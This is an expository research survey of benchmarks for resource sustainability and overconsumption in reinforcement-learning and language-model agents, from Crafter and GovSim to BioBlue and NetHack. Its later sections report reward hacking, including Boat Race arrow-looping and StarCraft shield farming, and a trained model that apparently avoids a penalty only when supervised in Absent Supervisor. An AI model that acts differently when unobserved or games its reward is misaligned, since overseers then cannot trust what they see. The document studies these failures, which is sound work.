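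*Mars* (2024), which introduces a modified version of Crafter, lists settings for the original game in which a cut tree becomes grass. It describes trees as inexhaustible in altered worlds where cutting one leaves another in its place. These settings don't establish how trees behave in Craftax, which is a separate program, but checking its code would.

If the tree remains after harvesting, the agent can stand in front of it and collect wood indefinitely. The ninth unit then does no more harm than the first, and Sustainability tests only whether the agent obeys a rule. If the tree disappears, the wood supply can shrink, but the limit still isn't based on how much harvesting the forest can sustain. Each episode also begins with a new world, so damage to the forest doesn't carry over to later episodes.

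An agent can break a harvest rule without depleting anything, because the rule restricts what the agent takes, while depletion depends on what remains and how fast it grows back. In the forest built by Shah and colleagues, a new tree appears about every 3.5 steps while nine are standing. Ignoring walking time, an agent could cut about 95 trees in 330 steps and still have nine left. It would have broken the Sustainability rule 87 times.

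An agent can also destroy its forest while obeying the rule. If a world began with eight trees that never regrew, an agent could cut them all down without a violation.

Sustainability tests whether an agent obeys a limit, not whether it can work out a safe one. Obedience is still worth measuring. Fishery managers set quotas partly because an individual fisher cannot see the whole stock, and a quota works only if fishers keep to it. An agent that reliably followed limits could be useful in the same way, provided someone else had worked out a safe limit.

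The current rule counts only the total harvest. With real regrowth, the agent would have to adjust its harvest to the state of the forest. Timing would also matter, because the same total can be sustainable when spread over an episode but not when taken all at once.

Regrowth would also give the agent a reason to spare trees even without a penalty, since cutting too many would leave it with less wood for later achievements. An experimenter could then train one agent with the penalty and another without it. If the agent without the penalty emptied the forest, the experimenter could compare its game reward with that of a hand-written policy that spared some trees, which would help show whether the reward was at fault.

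Designers would need to choose the growth rate carefully. If a tree took 600 steps to grow back, like a Craftax crop, its wood would have only about 0.2% of its original weight at γ = 0.99, and the average agent would die before the tree returned. Faster regrowth, or a forest that carried over between episodes, would let the agent experience the consequences of its harvesting. A persistent forest would give the agent a reason to leave trees for later episodes only if the agent had a longer effective horizon and the algorithm counted rewards from those episodes.

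The experimenter should then report the amount of wood harvested, the number of trees left, and how often the forest shrank too far to recover. The worst-decile mean would be useful for tree losses too. An agent that usually left a healthy forest but cleared it in one episode out of twenty could have a good average, but the average over its worst 10% of episodes would show the damage.

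## Harvests shared by several agents

When several agents harvest the same stock, one agent may take an apple that another leaves. Even an agent that understands the resource perfectly may then do best by harvesting greedily, as in the pasture shared by ten foragers.

### An orchard with many pickers

In the orchard built by Perolat and colleagues, agents walk around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. The chance that an empty spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples are within two squares of it:

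| Apples within two squares | Chance of a new apple per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 0 | 0% | Never regrows |

Each agent learns separately with its own DQN and a discount factor γ of 0.99. It can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. A hit changes neither agent's score directly, but the removed agent can't collect apples, and the agent that fired has spent time aiming.

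One agent's score says little about the state of the orchard, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures for the group:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if all agents collect the same number of apples.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples.
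- Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning not removed by a beam.

In a 1,000-step episode, agents that collect apples at a steady rate throughout have a sustainability of about 500. If they collect steadily but the apples run out halfway through, it is about 250. Sustainability depends only on when agents collect apples, so agents that waited until the last few steps and then stripped the orchard would score close to 1,000. It therefore has to be read together with efficiency.

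The lone agent that learned to harvest sustainably did so on a small map, where even an agent moving at random sometimes picks every apple. Perolat and colleagues trained the groups on a larger map, where one agent can't pick every apple but several easily can.

For about 900 episodes, the groups did well because their members were unskilled. The agents wandered, picked apples when they came across them, and left plenty on the trees. Efficiency was near its peak, but sustainability was already falling steadily as the agents learned to head for dense clusters of apples.

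The agents then all became good enough at picking apples to strip the orchard, which left every one of them worse off. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had acted randomly, and nothing was left to regrow after about 500 steps.

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover after about 1,500 episodes and eventually rose slightly above their original levels. Meanwhile, peace declined as the agents learned to remove one another with the beam, at first only when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With fewer agents picking at once, the apples had time to regrow. In a separate experiment without the beam, agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. The recovery therefore seems to have depended on having fewer pickers, and is only weak evidence that the agents learned to hold back.

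### Territories

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and usually maintained a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven depleted most of the remaining map and earned less. The agent with the beam could expect to collect the apples it left, which fits the explanation that agents stripped the shared orchard because others would take what they spared.

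Perolat and colleagues also tested maps with four regions, where every agent had a beam. Walls with a single entrance made a region easier to defend and led to more inequality, because the first agent to learn to keep others out could collect most of the apples. The other agents eventually caught up when the regions were equally productive, but never did when apples were more densely packed in one region.

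Agents can have an incentive to fight over apples more than is good for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, but the average score was highest when seven agents did not use it.

### Why one agent does not hold back

Suppose five agents share ten apples, and each can either pick two now or leave them. Every apple left becomes two in the next round. The agents then divide all the apples equally and the game ends.

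| Number of others who leave their apples | This agent leaves its apples | This agent picks its apples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Picking earns the agent 1.2 points more than waiting in every row. But if all five agents pick, each gets two points instead of the four each would get if they all waited.

The rule for a single harvester was to leave an apple if γ(1 + g′) is at least 1, where g′ is the extra regrowth from leaving it. If n agents share the later harvest equally, each receives γ(1 + g′)/n. With five agents and no discounting, an agent following this rule would leave an apple only if it would become at least five apples.

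The same reasoning applies to the orchard of Perolat and colleagues. Suppose an isolated apple has six empty spots within two squares. If the apple stays on the tree, those spots together produce about 0.06 apples per step. Ignoring walking time, collecting the new apples as they appear is worth about 5.9 points at γ = 0.99, compared with one point for picking the isolated apple now. A single planner controlling all the agents would leave it. But if twelve agents shared the new apples equally, each could expect only about 0.5 points from leaving the isolated apple, so each would do better to pick it. If another agent is likely to take it anyway, leaving it is worth even less.

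The planner in this example has the same discount factor as the agents, so short-sightedness is not needed to explain the depletion. Whether the reward is at fault depends on the designer's goal. If each agent is supposed to collect as many apples as possible for itself, one point per apple is the correct reward. If the group is supposed to collect as many as possible, each agent's own score is a poor proxy for that goal, even though the sum of all the scores matches it exactly.

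A commons problem can thus exist without any mistake in the individual rewards. It becomes reward misspecification when a designer uses those rewards to pursue a goal for the group. One could test whether competition between the agents explains the depletion by training a single network to control all twelve on the large map and rewarding it for their combined harvest. If the network still stripped the orchard, competition could not be the whole explanation.

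### Rewards that include other agents

Designers can also change how much weight each agent gives to the others' rewards. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* tested this in HarvestPatch, where a patch never recovers once its last apple is gone. Each 1,000-step episode had five agents drawn from a population of 30. The agents learned with A2C, an algorithm that, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly.

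The researchers described how rewards were divided by an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if an agent gets all the reward, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing while they get something. Each agent had a preferred angle and lost some reward when the actual angle differed from it. Agents with a preferred angle of 0° were selfish, and those with a preferred angle of 90° were altruistic.

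The table gives the average total reward per episode after training. In some populations all agents had the same preferred angle, while in others the angles varied around an average.

| Preferred angle, or average | Same angle for all | Varied angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | |
| 15° | | 553 |
| 30° | | 659 |
| 45° | 666 | 764 |
| 60° | | 861 |
| 75° | | 1,168 |
| 90° | 1,553 | |

The fully altruistic populations collected more than two and a half times as much as the selfish ones. Diversity had no clear benefit of its own in this game. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where the difference of about 100 points is small compared with the variation between populations.

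The altruistic populations also had unusually low equality, with a small share of the agents collecting most of the apples. The reward may have caused this, because it penalises an agent with a preferred angle of 90° for getting anything itself. Some agents may have stopped picking and left the apples to the rest, which would reduce the number of harvesters much as the beam did in the earlier orchard. The angle doesn't depend on the size of the harvest either. An agent that gets nothing has an angle of 90° whether the others collect one apple or a hundred, so the reward for altruism is also only a proxy for the group's welfare.

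The comparison may also favour altruism, because the researchers chose the strength of the social reward by testing which value worked best for altruistic populations. A different strength might have suited agents that preferred an equal division.

### Language models sharing a pool

More recent experiments use language models instead of agents trained to harvest. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues created in 2024, a group of language-model agents manages a shared resource for up to 12 rounds, each representing a month. The agents fish in a lake, graze a pasture or run factories that pollute a river, and the arithmetic is the same in all three scenarios.

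The pool starts with 100 units, and each agent privately decides how many to take. What remains then doubles, up to a maximum of 100:

next stock = min(2 × (stock − total harvest), 100)

The group can therefore take half the stock in each round without reducing it. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. In the original game, the agents discuss their harvests between rounds.

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define three of GovSim's measures as follows:

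- Survival time is the number of months for which the stock stays above 5 units.
- Survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months.
- Over-usage is the percentage of individual harvests that exceed the sustainable limit, which is half the current stock.

Over-usage can miss a collapse if it is calculated by comparing each agent's harvest with the limit for the whole group. If five agents each take 20 units from a full pool of 100, they empty it immediately, but over-usage is zero because no single harvest exceeds the group limit of 50.

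A single planner would take 50 units in each of the first 11 rounds and all 100 in the last, for a total of 650. A self-interested agent can also have a reason to hold back before the last round. If four others each take a tenth of the pool, each unit the fifth agent leaves becomes two. The others take 0.8 of a unit from those two, leaving 1.2. But if the others together take more than half of the pool, less than one unit remains, and the fifth agent does better by taking the unit now. GovSim is therefore partly a problem of trust, because an agent that expects the others to be greedy can do best by being greedy too.

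### How prompts changed the harvest

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of prompting a language model to play GovSim. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B shared the pool, and the researchers instructed each one to maximise its long-run harvest. They also removed the discussions, so the agents could learn about one another only from past harvests.

They report survival as the average percentage of the 12 rounds for which the pool lasted, which differs from GovSim's survival rate. The table covers four of their seven methods, with 50 games per scenario.

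| Method | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 47% | 21% | 12% | 155 |
| Theory of Mind | 63% | 20% | 14% | 207 |
| CFD | 84% | 50% | 44% | 342 |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 72% | 85% | 400 |

ReAct prompts the agent to reason about what it observes and choose the most useful action. In the pasture, its agents often requested half of the pool, aiming to leave enough for it to recover fully. This would be correct for a lone harvester, but two such requests are enough to empty the pool.

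With the Theory of Mind prompt, each agent predicts what the others will do and then chooses its best response. The agents expected heavy harvesting and tried to take their share first. Since all five reasoned alike, their predictions helped cause the overharvesting they expected. CFD adds a check that rejects any action based on an arbitrary convention.

Theory of Scene prompts each agent to work out whether the resource is shared and how the group should divide it. Agents usually concluded that they should split the sustainable half of the pool equally, so they coordinated better without communicating. However, the prompt contains part of the answer, because it instructs agents to divide a contested resource into shares. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part about whether the agents shared the resource, survival fell from 85% to 58%, because agents tended to divide the whole pool.

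ReAct agents kept the fishery going about four times as long as the polluted river, although the two scenarios had identical rules and numbers. The description of the resource affected how much they took, which suggests that arithmetic was not their only difficulty.

### Collapse after many good rounds

Yuan and colleagues also ran games of 120 rounds. In the fishery, the Theory of Scene agents kept the pool full until near the end and then used it up, which is the best plan when the final round is known. They failed much earlier in the other scenarios, where half the pasture games were over by round 12 and half the pollution games by round 28.

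Most of these collapses happened in a single round. The agents had been taking almost exactly half of the stock, but then divided the whole stock by the number of agents instead of dividing the sustainable half. If the chance of this mistake was the same in every round, it was about 6% per round in the pasture scenario and 2.4% in the pollution scenario. For 90% of games to survive 120 rounds, it would have to be below 0.1%.

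Five identical agents provide little protection against such a mistake. If only one agent takes 20 units from a full pool instead of 10, the group leaves 40, which regrow to 80. The pool empties only if all five take 20. Independent errors would rarely coincide like this, so the agents probably made the same mistake for the same reason. A hard limit on the group's total harvest would have prevented the collapse, but someone outside the group would have had to enforce it.

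None of these agents learned from rewards in GovSim, so a reinforcement learning reward for harvesting can't explain their failures. The researchers changed only the prompts, so the agents had no discount factor for the game and no chance to learn from an earlier collapse. The model also ran with its extended reasoning mode off, which may have made simple errors more likely.

### Attitudes, votes and imitation

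Shen and colleagues kept the discussions and told the agents how they felt about one another. They compared groups of three agents whose relations were all friendly with groups whose relations were all hostile, using four models and three kinds of relation. Friendly relations usually helped. For GPT-4.1, they raised a combined sustainability score by more than 80 points out of 100.

But the improvement came mostly from removing hostility. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 did about as well with no description of its relations as with friendly ones. Telling three agents that their relations were neutral, instead of leaving relations out of the prompt, lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. Each condition had only five runs, so smaller differences are uncertain, but the results suggest that a model that shows restraint in one version of GovSim may not do so when the prompt is worded differently.

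*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate fishery simulation with a less explicit task, in which agents had to infer how their actions affected their payoffs. They could punish others at a cost, see how much others earned, and vote on a rule for the group. A run ended if the stock collapsed or any agent starved, so harvesting too little could also cause failure.

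With fast regrowth, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted until the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically reached about round 30. Groups of smaller models sometimes starved when their initial instructions favoured altruism, because they harvested too little. With slow regrowth, smaller models exhausted the stock early whether their instructions were altruistic or selfish.

Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the information about others' earnings, or both. Groups survived for an average of 16 rounds with neither, 18 with only the earnings information, and 27 with only the vote. Plausibly, the most successful agent early on may be the one overharvesting, so copying it speeds up the collapse. A vote lets agents agree on a limit that applies to everyone.

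These agents were also only prompted. The experiments used models smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026, so they are better evidence of how shared harvests fail than of how often the best current models would fail.

### A learned policy that sustained a pool

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to allocate a shared pool among four people, who then chose how much to keep and how much to return. The agent's reward was the total amount that the people kept over the whole game.

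The pool started at its maximum of 200 units. According to the paper's equation, each unit returned added 2.4 units to the pool. If the agent allocated everything from a full pool, the group had to return about 42% of it to refill the pool. But if the next allocation was equal, a person who returned one unit could expect only 0.6 units back, a quarter of the 2.4 added, so each person did better by keeping the unit even though returning it was better for the group.

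Koster and colleagues compared the trained allocator with three fixed rules. The equal rule gave everyone the same amount, and the proportional rule gave more to people who had returned more in the previous round. The mixed rule combined the two. Forty groups played under each method for up to 40 rounds, without knowing when the game would end.

| Allocation method | What happened by round 40 |
|---|---|
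| Equal | All four people were still active in 5% of games |
| Mixed | All four were still active in 30% of games |
| Proportional | At least one person was still active in 60% of games, but never all four |
| Trained allocator | At least one was still active in 65% of games, and all four in 55% of those |

Under the equal rule, people could keep everything and rely on others to refill the pool. The proportional rule discouraged this, but someone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and could never recover. A single person often ended up maintaining the pool.

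The trained allocator gave more when the pool was full and less to people who had returned little. It often cut people off completely, but usually only briefly. People kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule, although the allocator was not rewarded for equality.

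The improvement in survival was smaller. The trained allocator kept 65% of pools going to the end, compared with 60% under the proportional rule. About 36% of its games kept all four people, compared with 30% under the mixed rule. Its main advantage was combining a productive pool with broad participation.

This allocator avoided several of the problems that harvesting agents face. Its reward counted everyone's gains, which gave it an incentive to protect the pool, and it could change how much each person would gain by returning units. It could also exhaust many simulated pools before it managed one for real people. Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people in several hundred recorded games, and the allocator learned by managing pools for these simulated players.

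The method depends on the simulated players behaving like real ones, and in this experiment the two groups' results matched closely. After studying the allocator's choices, the researchers wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The rule performed about as well as the allocator and was more popular with the players, so a designer could use reinforcement learning to discover a policy without using the trained agent to manage the pool.

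## Benchmarks in which an agent can have too much

In most of the environments described so far, one more apple, fish or unit of energy never lowers the agent's reward. But drinking far too much endangers an animal, just as drinking too little does, so its body keeps the amount of water within a narrow range. Biologists call this homeostasis. A reward that rises with every unit consumed therefore models a bodily need incorrectly once the agent has had enough.

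### Three rewards for the same meals

The table compares three rewards for an agent that needs 10 units of food a day: a linear reward of one point per unit; a reward of ln(1 + food), which has diminishing returns; and a homeostatic reward that subtracts one point for each unit above or below 10.

| Food eaten | Linear | Diminishing returns | Homeostatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.79 | −5 |
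| 10 | 10 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.04 | −10 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.71 | −30 |

With diminishing returns, the second ten units are worth only about a quarter as much as the first ten, but the reward keeps rising. Payne's foragers had this type of reward and still gained by hoarding. ForageWorld's threshold reward stops rising but doesn't fall. Only the homeostatic reward makes 10 units the best amount.

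The difference is larger if the agent also needs 10 units of water. Under the linear reward, 20 units of food and no water score the same as 10 units of each. With diminishing returns, the balanced diet scores 4.80 and the food-only diet scores 3.04, but 120 units of food would make up for having no water. Under the homeostatic reward, no amount of food can make up for a lack of water.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined reward as the fulfilment of a bodily need. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the usual formula:

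r = β(D_now − D_next)

Here D is the distance between the body's state and its ideal state, and β sets the scale. With β = 1, an agent that eats until it goes from 4 units to an ideal of 10 gains 6 points, and loses them if it continues to 16. It gains nothing by going hungry so that it can eat again, because it loses as many points getting hungry as it gains from the next meal. Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

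A homeostatic reward removes the incentive to take more than the body needs, but it does not protect the food supply. If the agent needs 10 units a day and the supply regrows only 5, the agent will still eat everything.

### Pihlakas's gridworlds

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes eight small worlds that test such objectives. Pihlakas first released it in 2024 and revised it in November 2025. In the experiments, each world had a 5 by 5 grid of open squares.

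- In Danger Tiles and Predators, the agent has to find food without getting hurt.
- In Food Homeostasis, it has to eat neither too little nor too much.
- In Food Sustainability, food stops growing if the agent eats it all.
- Food-Drink Homeostasis adds a second need. Two further versions add gold, and then gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit.
- In Food Sharing, two agents depend on one food square.

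In Food Homeostasis, the agent observes how much food is in its body. It earns points for eating and loses points when the amount is below a lower threshold or above an upper one.

In Food Sustainability, the agent earns points only for eating. New food squares appear at random places, more slowly when few remain and never again once none are left. No food grows anywhere while the agent is eating, so it has to take breaks.

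In Food Sharing, the food never runs out, but only one agent can eat at a time. An agent earns points for eating and for letting the other eat. It loses points for hunger and for moving, but not for overeating. The task tests whether agents take turns. In GovSim, greed also shrinks the supply.

Pihlakas trained DQN, PPO and A2C agents for about a million steps, repeating each experiment 100 times from scratch. He also tested an agent that moved at random, an agent that followed handwritten rules, and GPT-4o-mini, which he ran once per world. The table gives average scores in worlds whose layout changed between episodes. For the trained agents, it shows the best of three network designs. The first column gives scores on a simple warm-up task with no limit on eating.

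| Agent | Unlimited food | Homeostasis | Sustainability | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | 9.04 | −87.45 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | 1.91 | −81.79 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | 4.67 | −88.87 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | 1.66 | −88.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | 1.05 | 11.35 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 0.64 | 41.50 |

The random agent scored higher than every other agent on the Sustainability benchmark. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes a while to find its first meal, and by then food has spread across the map. The reward counts only food eaten, so the trained agents did badly by their own reward, and changing it would be the wrong fix. DQN is the clearest example, because it was excellent at finding food when the supply was unlimited. A2C could barely find food even then, so its low score may have little to do with depletion.

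The trained agents also had many fresh worlds in which to learn from their mistakes. Short-sighted learning therefore remains a likely cause, but Pihlakas doesn't report the discount factor or how much food remained. It is also unclear how high a good agent could score, because the handwritten agent, which sets the standard elsewhere, has no adequate rule for sparing food.

At least some of the agents that scored poorly on Homeostasis seem to have starved rather than overeaten. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two. When the layout was fixed, two of the three A2C designs also scored −92.75 with one need, and all three scored −185.50 with two. Overeating would be unlikely to produce identical scores, because each score would depend on how soon the agent found the food. The simplest explanation is that these agents never ate or drank. With gold available,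 GPT-4o-mini's score rose to −169.05, which is consistent with the model collecting gold while still ignoring both needs. The environments record hunger and overeating separately, so publishing those figures would show which one caused the low scores.

Fixed layouts made Sharing much easier for some agents, and the best PPO design improved to −3.64. They helped only a little in Homeostasis, where the best DQN design reached −72.91, still far below the handwritten agent's 8.20.

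### Language models that keep consuming

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map and gave language models only numbers. At each step, the model saw the current state, all its earlier actions, and the rewards for them, with a separate reward for each objective. It then replied with how much to consume. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per task for each model. Neither model was trained on the tasks.

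In the sustainability task, the stock P changes after a harvest h according to

next P = min(20, (P − h + 1)^1.1)

From a full stock of 20, a model can take 5 units per step indefinitely. If it takes everything, one unit grows back, and the stock is full again after seven steps without harvesting. Mistakes are therefore reversible, although the prompt states that nothing will grow back. Claude 3.5 Haiku took somewhat too much, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one run, it ended up repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stayed at its maximum.

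In the second task, the model had to keep one bodily level near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points per step for each unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

With two such levels, both models sometimes drove one of them far above its target. GPT-4o mini controlled both levels well for 41 steps of one run, then kept raising the second until it was more than 200 units too high. In another run, its consumption rose to 15, 20, 25 and so on, with a few interruptions, reaching 325 at step 99, when the level was almost 11,000 units above its target. Under the task's reward rule, the model was earning 325 points for consuming and losing about 110,000 for the excess.

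In the last task, the model could add up to 10 units per step, split between two totals that started at 110 and 120. Each unit added to a total earned less than the one before, and the model lost points if the gap between the totals grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. Its harvest was worth about 254 points, compared with 337 for an even split, and it lost about 21,000 more points for the imbalance. A hint about balance in the prompt improved performance but did not eliminate such failures.

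Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these patterns by reading the logs, and they present selected runs without failure rates. Some runs went well from start to finish. Both models are small and, by late 2026, old. The experiments show that such drift can happen after dozens of sensible steps, but they do not measure how often it happens in current models.

### A drive to maximise, or a habit of counting?

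Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to those of a runaway optimiser, an agent that pursues one quantity without limit. They suggest that models may fall back on maximisation when uncertain, or that their training added different objectives together, which can make neglecting one of them acceptable. They acknowledge that the failures were not true specification gaming, because the desired action always earned the most reward.

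A rival explanation is that the models were continuing patterns in their own earlier replies. This was one of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's original hypotheses, and it is the only explanation mentioned in the abstract of another version of *BioBlue*.

The published runs fit this explanation well. Consumption of 15, 20, 25 and 30 looks like counting in fives. In a run of the balancing task, GPT-4o mini divided its 10 units as 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, until it reached 0 and 10 and stayed there. In the run that ended more than 200 units too high, consumption near the end fell from 10 to 3 one unit at a time. A maximiser would have no reason to reduce its consumption like this, or to leave food unharvested in the sustainability task.

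However, pattern continuation alone doesn't explain why the models managed a single need so well, and the abstract leaves that question open. Hiding the model's past actions would help test whether pattern continuation causes the runaway consumption. The current numbers are enough to choose a good action in these tasks, so if the runaway consumption stopped, the history was probably causing it.

### The AI Safety Gridworlds as text

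In several of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, both of the deep reinforcement learning agents they trained earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score for what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the worlds into text for language models. Two of them matter most here:

- In Boat Race, the agent gets 3 points for entering an arrow square clockwise and loses 1 point per step. The hidden score measures progress round the track. Stepping on and off one arrow earns as much as completing laps, at most 25 points in a 50-step episode.
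- In Absent Supervisor, the short route crosses a square that costs 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes. The hidden score always subtracts the 30 points.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without training them. The prompt contained the grid and the possible moves, but no goal or reward.

| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed / hidden | Boat Race, observed / hidden |
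|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming without training. That seems too strong for Absent Supervisor, where the models usually took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. The models had no information about the penalty, so they can't have been exploiting its absence. The observed score is higher because it leaves out half of the penalties.

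In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off an arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so it failed partly because it lacked this information. Çağatan and Zhao consider this a minor cause, because the Thinking model scored 48 without that instruction.

They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt a task several times and makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. The scores after training are approximate.

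| World and model size | Observed, before → after | Hidden, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 → 40 | −62.5 → 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

The Absent Supervisor figures for the 7-billion-parameter model come from the two of three runs that learned the task, and the 14-billion-parameter runs in both worlds ended before training had fully converged. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two scores without making the models safer. The gap did widen, but the hidden scores also rose substantially, because the untrained models could hardly do the tasks.

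More worryingly, the scores also suggest that in Absent Supervisor the larger model, with 14 billion parameters, usually avoided the penalised square when supervised and crossed it when unsupervised. A model that always took the short route across the square would average 35 points minus its number of steps, so it could not reach 40. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores are consistent with crossing every time.

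Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- An algorithm that gave credit for individual steps produced the same behaviour.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor.
- Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of 2 made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied actions had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the model's output incoherent.

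They blame poor exploration, arguing that a competent model finds a rewarding shortcut at once and never tries the safe behaviour. But more exploration couldn't have closed the gap in these two worlds, because the behaviour the designers wanted earns no extra reward. Laps earn no more than stepping back and forth, and the short route earns more than the safe one when nobody is watching.

Poor exploration better explains the failures in Island Navigation, where the reward and the hidden score are the same. The smaller models walked into the water, which ended the episode and avoided the penalty for further steps. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points, and one of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach it.

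### From small grids to survival worlds

Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one, but passing the test proves little. If DQN depletes the food on a map of 25 squares, it will probably have more trouble learning restraint on a large map, where the effects of overharvesting are harder to notice. Pihlakas's homeostasis scores don't support a similar prediction about overeating, because the agents may have failed by starving instead.

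Some failures also depend on how easy it is to consume resources in a small task. In BioBlue, a model can take 325 units by writing one number. An agent in Crafter has to find each meal, and its food level has a maximum, so a tendency to overconsume would have to appear in another form, such as gathering materials the agent never uses.

Small worlds are most useful for finding rare failures. Pihlakas trained each agent 100 times and saw cases where DQN performed well in 95% of runs and failed badly in the other 5%. Training in Craftax takes far more steps, and the wood-harvesting experiments had only three runs per setting. A failure that rare would not appear in three runs about 86% of the time.

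## Misleading scores in Freeciv and NetHack

Many games have a scoring system that researchers can use as a reward. One is NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987. To win, the player must descend through about 50 randomly generated levels, fetch an amulet and escape with it, while finding enough food to stay alive. Winning, or "ascending", is so rare that an agent rewarded only for that would have nothing to learn from, so researchers usually reward increases in the game's score instead.

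*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge competition "camped" on the early levels, killing monsters there over and over instead of descending.

### Why camping paid

According to NetHackWiki, killing a monster earns four times its experience points. Each new dungeon level earns only 50 points, though levels beyond the twentieth earn another 1,000 each, up to 10,000 in total. Descending from level 1 to level 10 therefore earns 450 points, the same as killing monsters worth about 113 experience points in total. Deeper levels are also more dangerous, and an agent can't score any more points after it dies.

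Whether camping leads to a higher score depends on how well the player can survive. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports that the average winning game by a human scores 6.98 million points, while the best entry in the competition had a median of 5,300. Ascending usually doubles the score, so a perfect planner would have a strong reason to win. An agent that would soon die further down scores higher by camping, much as Craftax agents avoided the dungeons when every achievement was worth one point.

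The competition's rules made caution even more attractive. Hambro and colleagues ranked entries by number of ascensions and then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so median score decided the ranking. An agent that always scores 5,000 would rank above one that scores 50,000 in 40% of its games and 1,000 in the rest, because the second agent's median is 1,000, even though its average is 20,600.

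Dharna and colleagues write that the agents learned to camp, but their designers probably chose some of that behavior. Hambro and colleagues write that some entries were intentionally restricted to the top levels, and the three best entries overall were hand-written programs. The best entry in the neural-network category seems to have stayed on the first level, but it learned only how to fight and followed hand-written rules to explore.

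Some agents trained on score do descend into the dungeon. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) trained one that reached dungeon level 5.4 on average, about as deep as an agent they rewarded for exploring. They considered the score a sensible proxy for early progress but probably not enough to teach an agent to win.

Camping can also use up food. Hambro and colleagues think it contributed to the many deaths of characters that had fainted from hunger, because an agent that doesn't explore can easily run out of food. But hunger was also common for the overall winner, whose rules had it pray for help only once it was fainting.

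Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the strategy game StarCraft II in which agents exploited the reward by preserving a renewable resource. The designers wanted the agents to win the battle and rewarded them for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which regrow. Instead of destroying the units, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

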